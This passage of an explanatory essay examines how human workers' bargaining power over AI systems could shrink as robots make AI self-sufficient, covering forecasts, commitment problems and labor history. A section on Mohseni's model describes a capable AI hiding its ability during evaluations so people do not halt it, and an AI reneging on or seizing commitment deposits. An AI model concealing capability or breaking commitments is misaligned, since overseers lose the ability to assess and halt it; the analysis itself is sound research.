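To see why the dates usually come in this order, suppose ten occupations each add a tenth of an AI's output, and robots take over one a year. The first group of workers loses its leverage in year one. Workers as a whole lose their protection in year eight, because θ reaches 0.8, although the AI still employs people in two occupations. The AI can do without people in year ten.

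The order can change. Under Cotra's definition, a self-sufficient AI can be very inefficient. If it could produce only a tenth of its normal output without people, θ would be 0.1, and people would still have a lot of bargaining power. The usual order assumes companies automate for profit, so they first replace people in jobs that machines do well and leave a few awkward tasks until last.

Those awkward tasks can make a small group very powerful. Suppose the last of the ten occupations is repairing power-station turbines, which only 2,000 people can do, and the other nine all depend on it. A long strike by those people would eventually stop everything, so θ would still be zero after robots had taken over the other nine jobs. That would make the AI look completely dependent on people even though nearly everyone had lost their leverage.

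The 2,000 mechanics could become extremely rich. Mohseni notes that people may then be better off on average than before AI, even though most are worse off. How the majority fares then depends on how the people at the chokepoint treat them. Workers with this kind of leverage sometimes help others, as the Oakland dockers briefly did for the sugar refinery workers.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Debating Cotra later that year, Lee put the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen. Both forecasts are personal judgments, but readers of the debate can trace most of the gap to a few premises.

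The largest uncertainty is how quickly intelligence can solve hardware problems. In October 2025, Cotra told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Such AIs could have people build robots for them. She thought that within perhaps a year or two they might be doing all the work of making more AI, from gathering raw materials to repairing chip plants.

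Cotra has since written, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. That is a reason to expect the software sooner, but it isn't evidence that a year or two would be enough for the physical work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes an even bolder claim of hers, that superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, and calls for harder thinking about what such feats would take.

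Lee expects the physical work to be slow, partly because Starship's delivery robots, which he saw about six years before the debate, have spread more slowly than he expected. The robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great advance in hardware. Lee suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profits held them back.

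Thin profits would be less of a problem in the AI industry. Cotra expects it to adopt new automation within a couple of years of the technology becoming available, because the industry is lightly regulated, already automates what it can, and could buy suppliers that moved too slowly. This is convincing for chip design but less so for power grids and mines, which AI also depends on and which have regulators, old equipment and many other customers.

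Lee and Cotra also disagree about how many robots it would take. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can to a fleet of 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra talks of millions of bodies. Going from one million robots to 100 million takes nearly seven years even if the fleet doubles every year, so this difference explains a good part of the gap.

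A rough calculation suggests that enough humanoid robots could be built by Cotra's date. If they could work around the clock as well as people do, about 7 million of them could replace 30 million people who work 40 hours a week. Companies are on course to ship 50,000 in 2026. If shipments doubled every year, the total would pass 7 million in 2033. The robots' quality might still rule out her date, and many of them would be doing other work.

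Robot quality includes the cost of repair, which Lee thinks could keep humanoids uneconomic for a long time. He compares them to aircraft, which outperform birds in some ways, though nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Human hands may be similarly hard to match, since a cut finger heals and engineers have no equivalent process for steel and plastic.

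Human labor could also remain necessary for the last 1% of tasks. Lee expects companies to keep pairing cheap, specialized machines with people. A fixed robot arm might do 90% of a job if someone puts a box of parts beside it, and a robot that could fetch its own box would cost more than it saved. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pressed Cotra on this point, because AI depends on thousands of obscure components and nobody has much incentive to automate the production of each one. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take on many of these tasks together. She argued that the same thing happened in software, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models trained on a very broad range of text then learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time.

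Physical Intelligence's robots can tidy unfamiliar kitchens, which gives her analogy some support. But there is far less data for teaching a robot to free a rusted bolt than there was text for training language models.

Finally, AI might not need conventional robots. Cotra can imagine very capable AIs directing people and machines in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Forethought points out that some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days, and rats in about six weeks. A reader discussing Forethought's note argued that engineered organisms could come first and then build ordinary factories, mines and robots.

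Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but no animal that breeds so quickly can build a power station. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way to combine these abilities, though he thinks it might take decades. If it happened sooner, robot sales would give workers little warning. Until then, the AI would still need laboratory staff, who could refuse to do the experiments.

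Cotra thinks arguments like these rarely change minds because each side can dismiss the other's detailed arguments as a familiar mistake. People who expect slow change look at the past 150 years, when economies grew by about 2% a year through electrification, television and computers, and they have heard predictions of a great acceleration before. People who expect fast change look at the past 10,000 years, during which growth sped up many times over, and they have often heard of obstacles that turned out to be surmountable. Cotra says she leans toward the faster view.

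Neither forecast fits the record of robots very well. Cotra's requires AI to take over repairs in old power stations and mines within a decade, and robots have barely started on such work. But Lee's "less than 10%" leaves very little room for error over 20 years. Brooks, who was similarly skeptical about driverless taxis, was off by eight years on a forecast of only 14 years.

Workers could lose much of their leverage well before either date. Lee expects AI to be able to direct people through earpieces a decade before robots can do everything. If so, many workers could be easy to replace with other people within 40 years, even on his median estimate.

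### From 30 million people to 3,000

Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people. Suppose the number is 30 million. If it halves every *T* years, the time it takes to fall from *N*₀ to *N* is

*T* × log₂(*N*₀/*N*).

A drop from 30 million to 3,000 is 10,000-fold, or 13.3 halvings. It takes about 13 years if the number halves every year, and 8 years if it falls tenfold every two years. The table also covers the case where the true number today is 300 million.

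| How fast the number falls | Years from 30 million to 3,000 | Years from 300 million to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 8 | 10 |
| By half every year | 13 | 17 |
| By half every two years | 27 | 33 |
| By half every five years | 66 | 83 |
| By half every year for the first 99%, then by half every five years | 40 | 56 |

A tenfold error in today's number changes the answer by two years in the fastest case and 17 years in the slowest, but the rate matters much more. In the last row, which is closest to Lee's argument, automation removes 99% of the jobs in under seven years and then takes decades to handle the awkward tasks.

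The same arithmetic can be used to compare the two forecasts. Bringing 30 million down to less than one person takes about 25 halvings. The number would have to halve every five months to get there within ten years, or every two years to get there in 50. Neither Cotra nor Lee made a forecast this way, and the pace is unlikely to be constant, but researchers could measure a halving time.

Growth in production could offset the effect of automation on the need for human labor. If automation halves the human work behind each chip every year while companies double the number of chips they make, they still need 30 million people. Lee expects something like this. If machines took over 95% of a job and production then grew 20-fold, the job would employ as many people as before.

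If AI-run systems needed only a small number of people, paying them would be cheap. Paying 3,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $3 billion, a fraction of the price of one advanced chip plant, while paying 30 million people the same amount would cost $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year.

A workforce of 3,000 would be easy to recruit if many more people than that had the right skills. It would also be easier to coerce than a large one. Forcing 30 million people to work would take guards and informers in many countries, whereas 3,000 could be housed with their families in a few closely watched compounds. Coercion would be harder if the 3,000 had to work at a thousand separate mines and power stations.

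If nobody else could do the work, the 3,000 would have enormous leverage, and a group that small could agree on its demands fairly quickly. But they could also accept a very generous offer that benefited only them.

### What to watch

Collier asked both of them what they would look for over the next two or three years. They named much the same things.

| Indicator | Would favor Cotra's view | Would favor Lee's view |
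|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Steady improvement, or a good hand that is merely expensive | Little progress, with no one able to build a good hand at any price |
| Humanoid output | Fast growth, with buyers using the robots for ordinary work | Few humanoids, even as other robots improve quickly |
| Cost and repairability | Cheap robots that run for years and are quick to fix on site | Frequent trips back to the factory |
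| Automation in the AI supply chain | Machines take over more tasks every year, including repairs | Machines do 95% to 99% of each job, and people keep the rest |

Cotra would like to know whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, mass production might bring the price down, but the wait could be much longer if nobody knows how to build one. Epoch AI's scale for robot skills could help track progress. It runs from laboratory demonstrations under severe constraints, through reliable laboratory performance and limited pilots, to commercial use that has proved its value. If robots that can fasten a bolt inside a cabinet reached the pilot stage by 2029, that would be good evidence for Cotra's view.

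Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, but most of the humanoids shipped so far entertain people, serve as research equipment or record training data. Lee was thinking of robots cheap and reliable enough to make up for their poor hands, perhaps working on machines redesigned with bigger knobs. The number of hours of paid work that humanoids do between repairs would therefore be a better test than the number shipped.

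If specialized robots took over much of the AI supply chain while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see evidence that AI's need for people was shrinking, while Lee would see a sign that people were still essential. A chip plant that cut its staff from 1,000 to 100 would fit both views, but what happened to the remaining 100 jobs would help decide between them.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like to measure how much AI speeds up work at every stage of the supply chain, from designing chips to making the equipment that chip plants use. Mohseni likewise recommends monitoring how much of AI's labor, chips and power still depends on people, as well as what AI can do.

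Workers could still misjudge their leverage if they looked only at the total number of people the AI needs. In the turbine example, that number falls to 2,000, but those 2,000 can stop everything. A useful count would also record how long each site could run without its remaining staff and how many other people could do their jobs.

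## Bargaining while the leverage shrinks

Technicians who expect robots to weaken their position have good reason to bargain early. But an agreement they reach before the robots arrive has to hold afterward, when the AI or its owners will have much less reason to keep it.

### A promise the AI would later break

In the logistics network, the technicians settled for 35 units and the AI got 65. Suppose new robots would raise the total from 100 to 130 and let the AI get 105 without the technicians, who could still get 10 elsewhere. Agreement would then add only 15 units to what the two sides could get separately. If they split that gain equally, the technicians would get 17.5, half of what they get now, and the AI would get 112.5.

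People will keep the robots out if they can, because a halt preserves their 35 units. But the halt also wastes 30 units that the two sides could have shared.

| Outcome | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| People halt the robots | 35 | 65 |
| The robots arrive and the two sides bargain again | 17.5 | 112.5 |
| The robots arrive and a binding promise gives people 40 | 40 | 90 |
| The robots arrive and a binding promise splits the extra 30 equally | 50 | 80 |

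A binding promise of 40 would leave both sides better off than a halt. But once the robots were running, the AI could reopen the talks and get 112.5 instead of 90. People can foresee this, so an unenforceable promise gives them no reason to let the robots in.

The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). As with strikes, both sides would do better to settle in advance than to fight. But a state whose rival is growing stronger may attack anyway, because the rival cannot credibly promise to keep offering today's terms. Robert Powell stressed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. When the shift is small, the rising side can compensate the other side in advance.

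The same is true of the robots. Suppose the figures in the table are yearly, and the robots will work for only one year. People would lose 17.5 units that year, so the AI could make up for it by paying them 52.5 instead of 35 the year before. The AI would get 47.5 in the first year and 112.5 in the second, or 160 in all, compared with 130 if people halted the robots. People would not have to trust the AI, because they would be paid first. But if the robots worked for ten years, people would lose 175 units, and the AI has only 100 to share in the year before the robots arrive. It would have to hand over something that keeps its value, such as land, power stations or shares.

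### When people would halt the transition

Mohseni models this problem in two periods. People and the AI reach a first agreement, after which people can halt the move to more capable, independent AI and keep what they have. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger. People halt if the second agreement would give them less than the first. A halt becomes more likely the more independent the AI will be and the better it will bargain.

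In Mohseni's worked example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable. He solved it for 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When the AI did not care about them, people halted in 65% of the combinations, even though some later division would have left both sides better off.

When the AI cared moderately about people, giving their welfare a weight of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, wasteful halts rose to 86%. Such an AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose in the second. At a weight of 0.99 the share fell to 43%, and at 0.998 or above there were no wasteful halts. These percentages depend on the values he chose, but they show that a good relationship today does not by itself solve the problem.

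The model treats people as one party that can stop the transition everywhere. The technicians can refuse to install robots in their own network, but they cannot stop a rival network from using them. If a group can halt robots at only one firm, that firm may lose its customers, and the group would then keep less than 35 units.

A right to halt is also useful only if people know when to use it. In Mohseni's example, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but they think such AIs are rare enough to let one that seems weak continue. A capable AI therefore benefits from seeming weak. If continuing is worth 50 to it and an evaluation has a 40% chance of exposing the deception, the AI will hide its ability whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than 30. An AI that cares about people might do this too, so the deception would not reveal its goals. Owners have a similar reason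 to hide how well their robots work until the technicians have signed a contract.

### Striking early, blocking robots or trading consent

An early strike uses leverage while it is high. But if a strike raises people's share from 35 to 40 this year, they will still get only 17.5 after the robots arrive, unless they also win terms that outlast the contract. German unions had this problem in 1920. They had saved the government from the Kapp Putsch, but it kept few of its promises once it needed the unions less.

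Blocking the robots is simpler, because the technicians do not have to trust anyone. They gain 17.5 units from each year of delay, but the AI loses 47.5, so it would pay a lot to anyone who helped it get around the block. The technicians would have to keep out replacements year after year, and their customers would go without the extra output.

People could get more by trading their consent for lasting terms than by halting or waiting. If a halt is what happens without a deal, the two sides are bargaining over the extra 30 units, and an equal split leaves people with 50. If people give up the right to halt and wait until the robots are running, they get 17.5.

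Someone still has to enforce the terms. Suppose the AI promises people 40 units and deposits 25 with a bank, which will pay the deposit to them if the AI breaks the promise. Breaking it would then raise people's fallback to 35 and lower the AI's to 80. A new bargain would give the AI 87.5, less than the 90 it gets by keeping the promise. Any deposit above 22.5 would leave the AI worse off for breaking it.

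A bank deposit works as a commitment device for human owners if courts can make the bank pay. An AI with its own goals might eventually be able to seize the deposit. Mohseni warns that any such device has to bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides also have to negotiate the device's terms, and people will get worse terms the longer they wait. He therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt the transition.

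### Voting rights as a lasting promise

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that nineteenth-century elites in Western Europe gave poorer people the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The threat was temporary, so an elite could promise higher public spending while crowds were in the streets and stop paying once they went home. Voting rights made the promise more credible because they gave the poor a say in later decisions. Britain, for example, passed its Reform Act of 1832 after riots and widespread fear of revolution, although that law gave the vote mostly to middle-class men.

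Their model also implies that voting rights are less necessary when the poor can threaten revolt often, because the elite then has to keep its promises to avoid the next revolt. Dockers are in a similar position as long as they can close the ports whenever a contract expires. The technicians need more than a promise because their threat may disappear for good.

The analogy is weakest here. After elites extended the vote, they still needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the new voters could organize again if someone tried to take the vote away. A self-sufficient AI would not need people in any of these roles. Voting rights also gave people influence over the government that commanded the police and the army, whereas a seat on the logistics network's board would be of little use if the AI could ignore the board.

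The analogy works better for human owners under an elected government. Workers could agree to robots in exchange for voting shares, or for laws that tax the robots' output. Owners might later campaign to repeal the laws, but they would have to win over the other voters. Even so, voting rights have not always lasted, and armies have overthrown many elected governments.

### The West Coast dockers' deal of 1960

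Unions have often traded consent for money and job security. In 1960, the West Coast dockers' union and employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The dockers gave up rules that limited load sizes and made employers use more men, or handle cargo more often, than the work required. They also let employers introduce new machines. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of the changes, and agreed to pay $29 million over about five and a half years for retirement benefits and guaranteed pay.

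The employers largely kept these promises. Cargo grew quickly during the 1960s, so the dockers hardly needed the pay guarantee. But the union had sold a lasting concession for a fixed sum, and the employers' savings were soon much greater than the payment. Partly registered men got much less from the deal, and later generations found fewer jobs on the docks.

Containers then moved much of the packing and unpacking of cargo away from the waterfront. In 1971, the dockers began a strike that lasted 134 days, partly over who would do this work and partly over guaranteed pay. They could reopen the bargain because shipping still depended on them. So the 1960 agreement is better evidence that workers can sell their consent than that a contract will protect them once their leverage is gone.

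### The East Coast contract of 2025

During the three-day dock strike of 2024, the East Coast union's president, Harold Daggett, demanded "absolute airtight language" against both automation and semi-automation, as Fortune (2024) reports. The contract settled in January 2025 gave him less. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but lets employers modernize their terminals with semi-automated cranes if they meet staffing guarantees, which give the dockers a say in how many people work there.

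The dockers also kept a share in the gains from an older technology, the container. East Coast employers have paid royalties on containers since around 1960, and this income rises with traffic. A royalty avoids the main weakness of the West Coast deal, which was that the union had to guess in advance how much the machines would save.

The contract runs until September 2030, and its terms have not yet been seriously tested, because employers have little reason to break a ban on equipment that would not pay for itself anyway. If fully automated cranes become cheap and reliable before 2030, employers will want much more when the contract expires. The dockers will still have considerable leverage then if ships need people to lash containers.

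### Hyundai and Atlas

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on production lines. The union at its South Korean car plants said it would accept no robots there without an agreement. By June, the union was preparing to threaten to strike to win job protection, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

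The workers struck for 60 hours, including their first full-day strike in ten years. Because the day and evening shifts each walked out, production lines stood idle for 120 hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* gives an industry estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. That is about 42 million won per vehicle, close to the price of a car, so Hyundai's lost profit must have been much smaller. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts lost sales at just over 1 trillion won.

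In late August the two sides reached a deal.

| Subject | What the workers got | What Hyundai kept or got |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A 4.1% raise in base pay, large bonuses and 15 shares each | Lower bonuses than the union had demanded |
| Jobs | 500 new production workers in 2027 and 2028 | No guarantee that robots would not replace existing jobs |
| Robots | Information about new technology and further talks about jobs | The union's agreement that robots were necessary |
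| Past disputes | An end to claims against the union for 21.17 billion won | No reinstatement of members it had dismissed |

The union estimated that the package was worth 40.84 million won to each member in 2026. Members approved it with 61.55% of the vote, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). The workers used the fear of robots to help win a generous pay deal, but they did not get the veto over robots they had demanded.

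Hyundai's promise to share information may still help the workers. A union that knows when the robots will be ready can strike before they arrive, and management would find it harder to hide the robots' progress. But sharing information does not oblige Hyundai to delay the robots or compensate anyone.

Hyundai also plans to use Atlas first in the US state of Georgia, from 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The Korean workers cannot directly stop production there by walking out in Korea. If the robots work well in Georgia, Hyundai will return to the Korean talks with a much more credible threat. It is too early to judge whether the terms on robots have succeeded, because the robots are not yet at work in Korea.

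The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 produced more specific terms. As Marciniak (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, studios cannot use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and cannot require writers to use AI. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on the writers' work. Technicians would face a similar gap if they won limits on robots but let their employer record every repair.

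In *Adapt or Resist?*, Parker (2022) compares two American cases from 1950 to 1975 and argues that a union's response to automation depends on how many different occupations it represents. This is one reason that three bargains in ports and car plants may be a poor guide to what power workers or mechanics would do.

### Why a strike might bring robots sooner

A common objection to strikes is that they encourage employers to automate. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) explains how a problem economists call holdup could lead to this. A firm builds a plant before it bargains with the workers who will run it. If the equipment has no other use, the workers can demand more, because the firm would lose its investment if they stayed away.

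In an invented example based on Presidente's model, a plant produces output worth 100 a year and its equipment costs 60. Workers get half of whatever the firm would lose without them. If the firm could recover the full cost of the equipment by using it elsewhere, it would lose only 40, so the workers would get 20. If the equipment would be useless elsewhere, the firm would lose the whole 100, so the workers would get 50 and the firm would have only 50 left to cover a cost of 60. A firm that foresees this will build fewer such plants or use robots that can replace the workers.

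The model assumes that robots replace people completely. In practice, a plant full of robots still needs mechanics, and the more expensive the equipment they look after, the more they can demand. Automation could therefore reduce holdup by assembly workers but increase holdup by mechanics.

Presidente tested the idea on 18 industries in 35 economies from 1993 to 2015. He treated an industry's equipment as more specialized if American firms bought less of it second-hand in 1994, and he left the United States out of the main test. Where equipment was highly specialized, strong labor institutions were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand employees a year. This held for constitutional labor rights, employee representation and the share of workers covered by union contracts. The share of workers who belonged to unions made no clear difference.

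The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole country or a whole industry in a given year, such as a national recession or a breakthrough in car-welding robots. But Presidente acknowledges that his data cannot prove cause and effect. He also measured the strength of labor institutions rather than how often workers strike, and the two can differ because workers with strong rights may rarely need to walk out.

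### What happens after actual strikes

*The robots strike back?* (2026) addresses the objection more directly by comparing strikes with robot adoption in 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017. It finds no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves predict more robots. Strikes are associated with more automation where industrial relations are lightly regulated, but with slower adoption in more regulated and cooperative systems.

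One plausible explanation is that employers in lightly regulated systems can respond to a strike by ordering robots without consulting anyone. Where they must consult workers or get their agreement, a strike may delay the robots until the two sides settle. If this is right, the same walkout could speed up automation in one country and slow it in another.

*Conflict or cooperation?* studied 25 rich countries from 1993 to 2017 and found more robots where institutions encouraged employers and workers to cooperate. This offers another explanation for Presidente's result. Strong labor institutions may coincide with more robots because workers who expect a share of the gains resist robots less, rather than because employers want to escape the unions.

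German works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, fit this explanation fairly well. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) report in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that fewer workers left or lost their jobs during automation in plants with works councils. The workers most at risk from robots also avoided pay losses. These plants gave more training when they adopted robots and were more productive afterward. Organized workers may therefore be able to improve the terms of automation even when they do not slow it.

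Higher pay can encourage automation without any strike. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar firms on either side of state borders, using American factory records from 1992 to 2021. A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average, so if 5% of plants would otherwise have adopted robots, about 5.4% would. This is stronger causal evidence than the international comparisons, but it concerns low-paid factory work and raises required by law.

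On this evidence, a strike that wins a large raise may speed up automation mainly by making labor more expensive, so the same raise agreed without a strike could have a similar effect. Winning shorter hours, better safety or a say in how robots are used might give the employer less reason to automate than a large raise would, although some of these terms also cost money.

Robots can also weaken unions, which makes it harder to tell what is causing what. Anelli and his coauthors studied 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to industrial robots, mostly because jobs moved from unionized industries to others. They found no clear fall in membership within the industries that adopted robots.

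### The threat of robots before they arrive

The threat of automation may reduce workers' pay even if their employer never buys a robot. In a model by Leduc and Liu (2024), this threat weakens workers in wage talks and keeps wages from rising as much as they otherwise would in good times. An earlier version, *Robots or Workers?*, explains that a firm with a vacancy can either hire a person or adopt a robot. Having both options strengthens the firm's bargaining position, but also makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them.

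Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American economic data, and it helps explain why wages move less than unemployment does. They did not directly observe anyone using robots as a threat. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, has more direct evidence from an American survey of workers. He finds that the threat of automation lowers pay in jobs that machines could do, even when employers have not automated them, and that the effect is greater where unions are stronger, possibly because unionized workers have more to lose. The paper is an unpublished manuscript, and jobs that are easy to automate may pay less for other reasons.

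If the threat already lowers wages, avoiding strikes will not protect workers from it. Whether a strike benefits the technicians depends on how much sooner it would bring the robots. Suppose the robots are due in eight years, and a strike would raise people's share from 35 to 38 units a year until they arrive, when it would fall to 17.5. Without the strike, people would get 280 units over the eight years. If the strike brought the robots forward by one year, they would get 283.5, and the wages lost during the strike might cancel the gain. If it brought the robots forward by two years, they would get 263.

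An employer can respond to a strike by automating sooner only if suitable robots exist. A car company can order more welding arms after a strike, but a power company cannot yet order a robot that repairs old turbines. Strikes by the workers who are hardest to replace may therefore do little to speed up automation at first, although frequent strikes in many countries would make robots that could replace them a better investment.

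The calculation also changes if the technicians strike for lasting terms. With a binding promise of 40 units a year once the robots are running, they would be better off if the robots came sooner.
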